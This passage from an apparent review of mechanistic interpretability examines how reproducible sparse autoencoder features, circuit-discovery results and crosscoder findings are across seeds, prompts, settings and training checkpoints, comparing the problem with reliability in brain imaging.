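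They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-70M, using three seeds. The share of live features that appeared in another SAE, by Paulo and Belrose's strict definition, rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, only 1,699 of the 16,384 features remained live when each input could activate 40 features. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

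The SAEs without the penalty were also unusually unstable. Their average cosine with the nearest neighbour was at most .32, compared with about .18 expected for random directions in a space of this size. Such a low starting point is easier to improve on than the better-matched SAEs in other studies.

Jedryszek and Crook also tested whether the features could steer the model. They added a feature's direction to the activations while Pythia generated text, and another language model judged whether the text had moved towards the feature's concept. The success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary SAE and 13.0% for the penalised one. These rates include only features with a valid description, which were all 300 sampled from the ordinary SAE but only 185 of 300 from the penalised one. If the features without a description count as failures, the penalised SAE's rate drops to 8.0%.

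The paper suggests that most of the benefit may come from the smaller dictionary, in which case an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 features might do just as well. It leaves that comparison to future work.

### Better features or the same arbitrary choice?

Runs with the same seed and data would agree perfectly even if their features were poor, so a method that raises agreement between runs also needs a test of feature quality that does not depend on agreement.

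In artificial data, the true features are known. Wang and colleagues generated data from 100 features in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time and some far more common than others. They trained each type of SAE on these data with ten seeds. For this experiment, they also froze the ordered SAE's features one by one during training, so that the later ones could be learned too.

| Type of SAE | Average cosine between runs | Average cosine with the true features |
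|---|---|---|
| TopK | .57 | .48 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | .54 | .50 |
| Ordered | .66 | .81 |

The ordered SAE's features were much closer to the true ones, so here the added agreement reflects better features. If each run matches the true features at .81 and the errors of different runs are unrelated, two runs should match each other at about .81 × .81, or .66, which is about the agreement observed.

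The same calculation for TopK gives .23, far below the observed .57. Matching adds some agreement by chance, but probably not enough to explain the gap, so the TopK runs seem to have made many of the same mistakes. In a second set of artificial data, with 32 true features in 16 dimensions, ordered SAEs were about as consistent as the best alternatives but reconstructed the data less well, so their advantage depends on the data.

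Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, trained SAEs on an image model's response to them, and checked whether single features could detect each object. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE was right 94% of the time and TopK 81%. Because each collage's four objects came from a set of 9 to 20, a feature that never activated would be right 56% to 80% of the time, which makes TopK's score less impressive than it sounds.

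They also measured how closely features matched the directions that image classifiers use to tell classes apart. With 32,000 features, the loosest archetypal version scored .50 to .62 on three models, compared with .17 to .31 for TopK. This test may favour archetypal SAEs, since a classifier's direction for rabbits tends to point towards the average rabbit activation, and archetypal features are also built from averages. Still, the two tests suggest that the constraint does more than make every run start in the same place. Both tests used image models, so they don't show whether the constraint would help with language.

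Even when no set of features is best, a shared rule such as Delisle and Tan's small penalty can be useful because it lets two teams compare their results, just as maps are easier to compare if they all have north at the top. But the teams would then agree because they used the same rule, so their agreement would not be evidence that the language model uses those features.

Choosing the more stable SAE can also mean choosing the less useful one. Cho and colleagues found that SAEs trained on text the model itself had generated were usually less stable than those trained on web text. Yet in 12 of 18 comparisons, classifiers using the output of the less stable SAEs were more accurate at tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. In five of seven models, the SAEs trained on model-generated text also had fewer features that activated often on random strings of tokens.

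## Circuits when the prompts or the settings change

To find the circuit behind a behaviour, researchers must choose prompts, a way of scoring connections and a cut-off. The studies below keep the model frozen, so any change in the circuit must come from one of these choices.

### From a behaviour to a circuit

A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI). After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a language model should predict "Mary".

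Researchers start by writing pairs of prompts. The clean prompt is the sentence above. The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, so the sentence no longer shows who receives the apple. Researchers also choose a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

Researchers next treat the model as a network of components joined by connections called edges. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 MLP blocks (which process each token separately) and about 32,000 edges. To score an edge exactly, researchers run the clean prompt, replace the signal on that edge with the signal from the corrupted prompt, and record how much the logit difference changes. This takes a separate run for each edge on each prompt.

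Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores at once. It uses the gradient, which is how fast the logit difference changes when the signal on an edge changes slightly:

EAP score = (clean signal − corrupted signal) × gradient

This is inaccurate if the gradient changes along the way. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) therefore moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps and uses the average gradient:

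EAP-IG score = (clean signal − corrupted signal) × average gradient

Finally, researchers average each edge's scores over all the prompts and keep the edges with the largest averages. According to Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, they generally keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a faithfulness of at least 80%:

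faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

Each term is a logit difference, and the baseline is the model with all its signals corrupted. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 fully reproduces the behaviour.

### How a cut-off magnifies small changes

Suppose a researcher scores five edges on two sets of prompts and keeps the top three each time.

| Edge | Average score, first set | Average score, second set |
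|---|---|---|
| A | .50 | .49 |
| B | .31 | .32 |
| C | .22 | .20 |
| D | .21 | .22 |
| E | .05 | .05 |

No score changes by more than .02, but the first circuit is A, B and C and the second is A, B and D. Researchers compare circuits with the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one circuit

Here it is 2/4, or .50. The Dice overlap, which brain imagers use to compare maps, would be .67 for the same two circuits.

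The Jaccard index also depends on the sizes of the circuits. If a circuit of 10 edges lies entirely inside one of 200, the index is only .05. But a low value can still be far above chance, since two random circuits of 200 edges in GPT-2 small would have an index of about .003.

### Resampling and rephrasing the prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025) measured how much EAP-IG circuits vary in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than, in which the model completes a sentence such as "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" with a later year.

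They changed the prompts in three ways. In bootstrap resampling, they drew prompts at random from the original dataset, so some appeared several times and others not at all. They also generated new datasets and paraphrased existing prompts. They did not paraphrase the prompts for the agreement task, so the last two columns of the table show averages over the five combinations of model and task that they tested in all three ways.

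| Change to the prompts | Jaccard index, all combinations | Jaccard index, same five | Prompts where circuit and model disagree, same five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | .56 | .43 | 38% |
| Newly generated prompts | .79 | .75 | 16% |
| Paraphrased prompts | .80 | .80 | 15% |

Resampling old prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones did, which is surprising because the two should cause about the same amount of sampling variability when the datasets are of equal size. The likely reason is that the prompts themselves differed, since the original datasets came from one paper and the software for generating new prompts came from others. On IOI, circuits for Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment but on only 15% of newly generated ones. The table therefore doesn't show that resampling is worse than paraphrasing in general.

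Many of the circuits were also very small. GPT-2's circuit for subject–verb agreement was a single edge, so its perfect index of 1.00 means little. Replacing one edge in a six-edge circuit lowers the index to .71. Méloux and colleagues began with the 30 highest-scoring edges and added more only until a path connected the input to the output, so this method did not ensure that the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour well.

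They then held the prompts fixed and changed the analysis. For the instruction-trained Llama on Greater-Than, they tried seven combinations of EAP variant, averaging method and type of intervention. Six gave circuits that disagreed with the model on 19% or 20% of prompts, so a researcher could not have chosen between them on accuracy alone. But the index between these circuits and the most typical one was as low as .09.

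In a GPT-2 experiment that varied several settings at once, the 330 resulting circuits partly overlapped. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

### Exact scores vary too

The gradient approximation causes only part of this instability. When Méloux and colleagues scored GPT-2's edges exactly, by direct intervention, an edge's importance still changed from prompt to prompt. Relative to their average, EAP's estimates varied even more than the exact scores.

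Averaging an edge's scores over more prompts reduces the standard error by the square root of the number of prompts, as adding participants does in brain studies. If the standard deviation of the scores were half their average, the standard error would be 5% of the average with 100 prompts and 1.6% with 1,000. Edges near the cut-off can have scores that differ by less than that, so the selection among them may still change. In image models, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that the overlap between repeated circuits rose steadily with the number of examples.

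### A better approximation

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) attributes part of the variation to a flaw in EAP-IG. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in a signal by the average gradient, so it ignores whether the signal was changing when the gradient was high. The paper's method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies the change in each step by that step's gradient and adds up the results.

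Suppose the input moves from corrupted to clean in two steps.

| | First step | Second step | True effect | EAP-IG score | CEAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge A | Signal +5, gradient 0 | Signal +1, gradient 1 | 1 | 6 × 0.5 = 3 | 1 |
| Edge B | Signal +1, gradient 1 | Signal +1, gradient 1 | 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

Edge B matters twice as much as edge A, but EAP-IG ranks A higher. Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate contributions, one per edge, CEAP always ranks edges correctly, while EAP-IG can rank them incorrectly. In a real model, later layers combine the signals in more complicated ways, so the proof doesn't guarantee that CEAP's rankings will be correct there.

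They tested both methods on two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia, using the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. From about 10,000 prompts per task, they drew four samples of 1,000 and compared the four resulting circuits, treating each sentence template separately. CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as or more than EAP-IG's.

However, CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful. Wu and colleagues think this is because both methods score edges while the whole model is running normally. But testing a circuit means fixing the signals on all the excluded edges, which also changes the signals on the remaining ones.

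The same paper explains why a circuit's faithfulness can be far from the ideal value of 1 on a single prompt. In one case it was off by about 20. This can happen when switching between the clean and corrupted prompts barely changes the full model's output. If the full model's output shifts by .01 and the circuit's by .21, the faithfulness is 21, even though the two shifts differ by only .20. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the shifts over all prompts before dividing, so that such prompts count for less.

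### Different templates, different circuits

Better scoring does not help if the model uses different parts for different prompts. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts written in several templates. In GPT-2 small, the templates for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges between groups. Circuits also differed between templates in the other tasks and in Pythia-160M, though the differences among the Greater-Than templates were mostly gradual.

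Wu and colleagues applied the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" to the prompt "The teachers the parent". The full model favoured the correct verb form in the second prompt by .12 in probability, and that prompt's own circuit favoured it by .07. The first prompt's circuit favoured the wrong form by .22. The two circuits had a Jaccard index of .13. Wu and colleagues present this as a single example, so it does not show how often such reversals happen.

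*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) gives an example of how the circuits differ. If an IOI prompt begins "John and Mary" and John is the giver, the model can identify the right name, Mary, as the second item in a pair. If the prompt begins "Mary and John", that rule fails, and the model relies on broader cues about parallel structure. The two circuits share an important later component but supply it with information in different ways.

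Mixing templates can make a circuit unstable even if every score is exact. Suppose one edge scores .40 in the first template and zero in the second, and another edge scores zero in the first and .40 in the second. In a sample with 52 prompts from the first template and 48 from the second, their averages are .208 and .192, so a cut-off of .20 keeps only the first edge. Another sample could easily have more prompts from the second template, and the same cut-off would then keep only the second edge.

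Rai and colleagues showed that a circuit can have high faithfulness without being a single mechanism. Their dataset combined two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −.17 on the box task. The circuit from the mixed dataset scored .92 on addition and .70 on the box task, at least as high as the circuit for each task alone. Of its edges, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 28% in both.

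They then compared variants of the same task, such as IOI with two people or three. In 43 of 136 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one circuit transferred, and in seven neither did. The typical overlap between the two circuits, measured by the Jaccard index, was .54 when both transferred, .55 when only one did and .45 when neither did, so overlap is a poor guide to whether one circuit can replace the other.

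Since people can phrase a task in endless ways, Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible. They also tested models trained to have mostly zero weights, which tend to have smaller circuits, and these still used different circuits for different templates. The problem is less severe for some tasks. When Rai and colleagues studied addition and the continuation of repeated sequences, they found that in every pair of variants, at least one variant's circuit transferred to the other.

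Wu and colleagues cite the earlier variance study for the claim that paraphrasing can change a circuit dramatically, but paraphrasing gave the highest average overlap in that study. The two results are compatible if the paraphrases were mild. Averaging over a dataset also hides differences that appear when each prompt has its own circuit.

### The method, the prompts or the model?

The two variance studies show that circuits vary for more than one reason. Exact scores vary between prompts, so the approximation cannot be the only cause. The method also contributes, because Méloux and colleagues got different circuits from the same prompts by changing the settings, and CEAP often made circuits more stable on the same samples. The differences between templates come from how the model processes them, but they make a circuit unstable only if researchers combine the templates. Neither study measured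 how much each cause contributes.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran circuit discovery for one task, IOI, on one model, GPT-2 small. The runs used 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was .04. The index was this low partly because the circuits varied in size, from 10 edges to 10,000.

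Mahale then turned each circuit into a short statement, of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, about which layers produce the behaviour and how widely it is spread. Two randomly chosen combinations of settings gave different statements 73% of the time. In about 48% of the circuits, the behaviour came mainly from early layers, and in 44% it came mainly from late ones. Keeping the measure of the behaviour fixed reduced the disagreement to 59%, but keeping the sample of prompts fixed left it at 73%. In this case the researcher's choices mattered far more than the sample of prompts.

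The circuits still contained information, because two circuits of equal size disagreed about the main layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits.

### Whole components are more stable than neurons

The size of a circuit's parts also affects how stable the circuit is. *CircuitKIT* (2026) searched for circuits made of whole components instead of edges, and circuits from three random seeds had an average Jaccard index of .80 to .92 across several model families.

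In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) suggest that such stability may not mean much. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in six tasks, then measured what share of each circuit consisted of parts found in at least half of the task's circuits. With EAP-IG, the median share was 88.6% for whole components and 3.9% for single neurons.

But the component circuits for different tasks were also similar, with an average Jaccard index of .56. Switching off another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as switching off its own. The neuron circuits were far more task-specific. A component circuit can therefore be repeatable because it contains the parts the model uses for nearly everything, much as the amygdala's response to faces alone is reliable but we can learn little from it about emotion in particular.

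The choice of scoring method had an even larger effect. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and a newer method, relevance patching, had an index of only .23, lower than the index between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

### Many correct circuits in one small network

An earlier paper by Méloux's group suggests that even an ideal method with unlimited prompts might not arrive at a single circuit for each template. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

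When each circuit was run on its own, with the rest of the network removed, 85 gave the right answer every time. The neurons in these circuits could be read as logic gates in 45,543 consistent ways, or about 536 per circuit. For example, a circuit can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

They also did the reverse, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm and the corresponding neurons in the network, then checked whether both gave the same output. Both algorithms had matches that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

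As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate.

Language models learn a huge number of tasks, which may leave less room for alternative circuits than there is in these networks. An XOR network also has only four basic inputs, so many circuits can match it on all of them, while a circuit in a language model has to work on varied text. Méloux's group accept that the problem might shrink in larger models, but argue that someone would have to show it.

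Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar problem in GPT-2. They searched for one subnetwork that could do IOI, then for a second, with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The two had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, a Jaccard index of .04. With all other edges set to zero, each subnetwork ranked the correct name above the incorrect one on every test prompt.

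Chen and colleagues deliberately looked for differences, so their result shows that subnetworks can differ this much, but ordinary repeats would not. The 96 shared edges may also be important. When the researchers removed only one subnetwork, which included those shared edges, accuracy fell to about 46%, even though over 90% of the other subnetwork's edges remained.

The exact edges in a circuit may not matter for some purposes. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used circuits of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B to build steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. With new samples of example texts, the circuits' edges had a Jaccard index of .77 for toxic language and .58 for sycophancy. The steering vectors had cosine similarities of .90 and .97, and they changed the model's behaviour by nearly the same amount each time. Each vector averages the directions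 of many features, so replacing some of the edges barely changes it.

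## Findings across checkpoints and retrained models

The SAE and circuit experiments so far used a frozen language model. Checkpoints and retrained models also differ in their weights, so a finding that changes between them may correctly reflect a difference between the models.

A finding can recur across models at three levels. Two models might behave alike or use the same algorithm, such as finding the repeated name in a sentence and copying the other name. They might represent the same information in corresponding subspaces. Or they might have matching individual components, such as an attention head or an SAE feature with the same role.

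### The same algorithm with different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG and the usual 80% threshold to find circuits for four tasks: IOI, Greater-Than, subject–verb agreement, and choosing "he" or "she" for a named person.

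Individual heads often changed roles. In IOI, name-mover heads do the last step by attending to the correct name and copying it. One head in Pythia-160M took on this role after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly lost it at 30 billion. Another head, which continues sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", lost that role late in training, just as a head six layers later became better at it. The model's performance stayed stable through these changes.

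The algorithm for IOI outlasted the heads. Tigges and colleagues first worked it out in the fully trained Pythia-160M. Some heads detect that a name occurs twice. A second group uses this to direct the name movers to the other name, while further heads make the repeated name less likely. At each checkpoint, the researchers identified the heads that filled each role and measured how much each step mattered:

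importance of a step = effect of disabling its heads / effect of disabling everything that could affect the same target

Once the circuit had formed, these scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. No score changed dramatically when heads swapped roles. But at a score of 50%, other mechanisms could also contribute, and they could change unnoticed. Tigges and colleagues also think more complex tasks might allow more varied algorithms.

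They also compared the lists of components in each circuit. These lists were more stable in larger models, but the pronoun circuit sometimes changed substantially even late in training. Some of this change may be measurement error, since circuits vary with the prompts even in a frozen model, and the pronoun circuits came from only 70 prompts. Finding the circuit twice at each checkpoint, with different prompts, would show how much of the change is error.

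### How a crosscoder follows features

If we follow features by training a separate SAE at each checkpoint and matching their features, a missing match is almost no evidence that the model changed. SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features even from the same model. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* found that two such SAEs shared between 1.1% and 3.9% of their features, counting only mutual nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least .7.

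A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning one list of features for several checkpoints at once. With two checkpoints, it computes:

f = σ(W_enc1 h₁ + W_enc2 h₂ + b_enc)

ĥ₁ = W_dec1 f + b_dec1

ĥ₂ = W_dec2 f + b_dec2

Here h₁ and h₂ are the two checkpoints' activations for the same token. Each feature has one activation strength, shared by both checkpoints, and a separate decoder vector for each. The sparsity penalty grows with the activation strength and the lengths of these vectors, so training shrinks a feature's vector towards zero for any checkpoint whose activations the feature doesn't help to reconstruct.

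Suppose a feature's direction vector is (0, 0) at the first of three checkpoints, (1, 0) at the second and (0.8, 0.6) at the third. The feature is absent at first, then appears, then rotates by about 37 degrees without getting weaker. If the vector shrank back to (0, 0) at a fourth checkpoint, the feature would have vanished.

Researchers first used crosscoders on language models to compare layers and to compare a model with its fine-tuned version. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied crosscoders with up to 98,304 features to 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. The crosscoders reconstructed each checkpoint about as well as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone.

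Most features followed one of two patterns. Some already existed in the model with random weights, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000, and most of these lasted for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Eleven checkpoints come before step 1,000, so a feature that formed then could last for at most 21 (66%). Most of these later features seem to have stayed once they had formed.

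The features' directions changed sharply around step 1,000, ending up nearly at right angles to their earlier ones. Since these features had barely formed by then, their earlier directions may mean little. Afterwards they rotated more slowly and stayed clearly similar to their first directions. Van der Wal and colleagues found a similar slowdown using probes, simple classifiers that predict a property such as part of speech from the activations. The angle between the subspaces used by probes at consecutive checkpoints stayed high until about step 10,000, then fell to around 20 degrees by the end of training.

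Simpler features tended to form first. Features that depend only on the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those that recognise a repeated sequence between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Tigges and colleagues found that attention heads which continue repeated sequences appeared much earlier, at around step 1,000, so the components involved in a behaviour need not all appear at the same time.

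Because a crosscoder gives each feature the same activation at every checkpoint, it might make features look more continuous than they are. Ge and colleagues checked this by training probes to predict, from one checkpoint's activations alone, when a feature was active. The probes' errors had an average correlation of −.87 with the length of the feature's direction, so a long direction usually means that the information about the feature is present at that checkpoint.

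Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, trained a continual series of SAEs to follow how features form and how their directions drift. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained one SAE per layer on activations pooled from a base model and all its checkpoints during further training with reinforcement learning. Their method keeps each feature's direction fixed across checkpoints, so changes can appear only in how strongly features activate. If a concept's direction rotated during training, one feature might weaken while another strengthened, whereas a crosscoder could show a single feature changing direction.

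### Features that matter at different times

A feature can be present without affecting the model's answers. *Position* (2026) gives the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond to one class of image. These neurons looked promising as parts of an explanation, but later work found that they were left over from early training.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore measured how much features affect subject–verb agreement. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on sets of two or three checkpoints from Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B. For each feature, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change if they switched the feature off. They then calculated how the effect was divided between the checkpoints:

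share at one checkpoint = |effect there| / sum of |effects| at all checkpoints

The table shows four features from Pythia-1B, at checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letters "-ans", as in "vans" | .53 | .33 | .15 |
| The word or word part "man" | .52 | .01 | .46 |
| Plural nouns for people | .02 | .68 | .30 |
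| Prepositions | .00 | .01 | .99 |

Early features tended to respond to particular words or endings, and later ones to grammatical categories. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stayed stable. Yet many of the most important features at 4 billion tokens mattered little at 286 billion, and many of the most important at 286 billion had mattered little at 4 billion. The model therefore kept performing well on the task while some of the features behind its performance changed, much as the IOI algorithm persisted while the heads implementing it changed.

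The shares don't show the size or sign of a feature's effect. A feature can have a share of .99 even if its effect is small, and one that favours the correct verb at one checkpoint and the wrong verb at another would look equally important at both. The effects are also gradient-based estimates, like the edge scores in EAP-IG.

Bayazit and colleagues compared the ten most important features for each of six languages in the multilingual model BLOOM. Overlap between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell between 6 billion and 55 billion training tokens, then rose between 55 billion and 341 billion. Performance was similar at the last two checkpoints, so the features were still changing after the model had learned the task. Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of those were for punctuation.

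Crosscoders trained with three different seeds reconstructed the activations consistently well, but as with SAEs, this does not show that they learned the same features. An individual feature's history could depend on the crosscoder's seed, even if the general shift from words to grammar does not.

### Reusing an SAE on a later checkpoint

Developers often train a model further after researchers have studied it, and an SAE from the old version may not fit the new one. McCann (2026), in *Features of SAEs are universal*, tested this on one layer of Pythia-70M, using checkpoints from step 3,000 and step 143,000, the end of training.

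The SAE explained .91 of the variance on the checkpoint it was trained for but scored −.86 on the other checkpoint. Always predicting the average activation would score zero. When McCann applied the single rotation that best lined up the two sets of activations, the score rose to .73, so much of the SAE's failure came from a change of direction rather than a loss of information.

McCann also reports how far the rotation is from no rotation. This distance implies an average cosine of about .72 between a direction and its rotated version, or an angle of 44 degrees. Even a moderate rotation can therefore make an SAE useless until someone corrects for it.

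McCann calls this the most dubious part of the work because it covers one layer, one seed and one pair of checkpoints. Those checkpoints also span nearly all of training. Fine-tuning usually changes a model less, so an SAE might work better after fine-tuning, but this test doesn't measure how well.

### Retrained models: behaviour and timing

Early studies found that even small networks differed when retrained. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues showed that networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, could learn either of two algorithms, depending on their settings and starting weights. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained with different random seeds and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently activated on the same inputs.

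The PolyPythias make it possible to study more seeds. Accuracy was similar across the ten seeds at each size, apart from two runs of the largest model that also had sudden spikes in their training loss. But models with similar accuracy can still answer different questions correctly. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

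Kappa peaked at about .7 around step 1,000, then settled at about .5 from step 10,000. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of .5 means they give the same answer to 62.5%. The early peak may reflect how little the models had learned. At that stage they relied mainly on word frequency, which left less room for differences. By the end of training, an explanation of one model's answer may not apply to another model, which may have answered differently.

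Simple mechanisms can still form at a predictable point in training. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) studied heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia. At each of 16 checkpoints, Trott ran the models on ten stories and recorded the average share of attention each head gave to the previous token.

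The highest share in each model began to rise between about steps 512 and 2,000. A curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in this measure across all seeds and sizes, although larger models started slightly earlier and reached higher peaks. The position of the strongest head varied more, but the curve could still fit well because it follows that head wherever it is in each model.

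*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied heads that help a model tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word, at all 154 checkpoints of nine Pythia-14M seeds. According to *Position*, the layers containing the most important heads varied between seeds. Researchers who describe a circuit as "layer 3, head 1" should not expect to find it there in a retrained model. The order of heads within a layer is also arbitrary, like that of features in an SAE.

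### Retrained models: matching subspaces

Directions are hard to compare between models because each model can use its own coordinates. Suppose one model represents "plural" along (1, 0) and "past tense" along (0, 1), while another has both directions rotated by 90 degrees, to (0, 1) and (−1, 0). If an SAE trained on the first model were applied to the second, its "past tense" feature would activate on "plural". Rotating the second model's activations back before applying the SAE would make the correct feature activate for each concept.

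McCann tested this idea on nine seeds of Pythia-70M. When McCann applied an SAE from one seed to the others, its average score ranged from −2.11 to .75 and was negative at every internal layer from the second block onward. Fitting a rotation for each pair of models raised the scores to between .85 and .99. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, so the coordinates of the models in each pair seem to be unrelated.

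These scores are weaker evidence for shared features than they look. The SAE also scored .94 to .98 on random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. A high score after rotation may therefore show only that the two sets of activations have a similar overall shape. To show that the features match, researchers would need to check whether the same features activate on the same tokens.

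McCann also found, puzzlingly, that features of SAEs from different seeds had an average nearest-neighbour cosine of .91 to .93 *before* any rotation. If the coordinates are unrelated, matching features should point in unrelated directions, and the nearest of several thousand would typically have a cosine of about .2. The SAEs may have started from the same weights and stayed close to them, as may also have happened in earlier comparisons of SAEs. If so, high cosines between features from different models are not evidence that the models are alike.

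Even a perfect match between subspaces does not determine individual features, because many different bases span the same subspace. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) works out what this means for probes, using a simple linear autoencoder with orthogonal feature directions.

For example, suppose the original readings are (1, 0) for a plural noun and (0, 1) for a past-tense verb. If the feature directions rotate by 45 degrees, the readings become (.71, −.71) and (.71, .71). A probe that takes .71 times the first reading minus .71 times the second still gives 1 for the noun and 0 for the verb. But the first feature alone now reads .71 for both, so it no longer distinguishes them. A label attached to one feature therefore stops being correct after the rotation, even though a probe that uses the whole subspace can work as well as before.

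### Retrained models: single attention heads

Attention patterns avoid the problem of coordinates, because they describe how much each token attends to each earlier token. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used these patterns to compare heads in 26 types of GPT-style model. They trained 50 copies of each model with two, four or eight layers, and five copies of each 12-layer model.

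They recorded each head's attention pattern on 100 prompts, then found the head in the same layer of another copy with the highest average cosine similarity. They repeated this for every other copy and averaged the scores. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer and .70 in the fifth. Middle layers were consistently the least stable. Allowing matches from other layers raised the scores only slightly.

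The way the score works could explain some of this pattern. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the middle layers differ most from the other heads in their own layer. In a layer where every head behaves alike, it is easy to match each one closely to a head in another model, even if no head has a specific counterpart. The middle layers may therefore look unstable partly because their heads are more specialised. A comparison with randomly chosen pairs of heads from the same layer would help to show how much of the apparent instability comes from the score.

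Agreement also fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of the attention pattern is identical in every head. That row is one of five in the shortest prompts but one of 50 in the longest, which probably explains some of the decline.

Bali and colleagues found that training with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, made attention heads substantially more similar across seeds. The residual stream, the running total of activations that every layer reads and adds to, was more stable than the heads. This fits the idea that models can contain the same information at the level of a subspace while dividing the computation differently between components.

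Bali and colleagues found that in deeper layers, unstable heads tended to affect the model's output more than stable heads in the same layer. A researcher who studied only the heads that recur in every model could therefore miss some of the most important heads in the model at hand. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable SAE features, by contrast, had little effect on average.

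## How far the comparison with brain imaging holds

Results in both fields can change for four kinds of reasons. The table lists them and how far interpretability researchers can control each one.

| Source of variation | Brain imaging | Interpretability | Control in interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument or fitting procedure | Scanner noise, head movement, choice of contrast and region | SAE seed, dictionary size, circuit-scoring method, cut-off | Researchers can fix every setting, but the choice may still be arbitrary |
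| Sampled inputs or people | Which people took part and which trials they saw | Which prompts or texts went into the analysis | More prompts are cheap |
| Change in the object itself | Sleep, mood, practice, ageing | Further training | Freezing the weights removes it |
| Differences between individuals | Lasting differences between people | Differences between models trained with different seeds | Researchers can train more copies, at great cost for large models |

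The last row means something different in each field. Researchers who calculate an ICC in fMRI want people to differ, because they are trying to measure those differences, whereas researchers who retrain a language model usually hope the copies will be alike, so that a finding from one holds for the others.

### Stable averages and stable subspaces

Task fMRI gives repeatable group maps but unreliable individual scores. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in sparse autoencoders, where the unstable features from different seeds covered much the same subspace but rarely matched one another. In both cases, the aggregate is more repeatable than the individual scores or features.

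Group maps and shared subspaces are stable for different reasons. A group map is stable because the errors in different people's scores cancel out in the average. Scanning each person for longer also reduces those errors, which can make the individual scores more reliable. A shared subspace involves no averaging. Each SAE covers the subspace by itself, and the seed affects which directions it uses.

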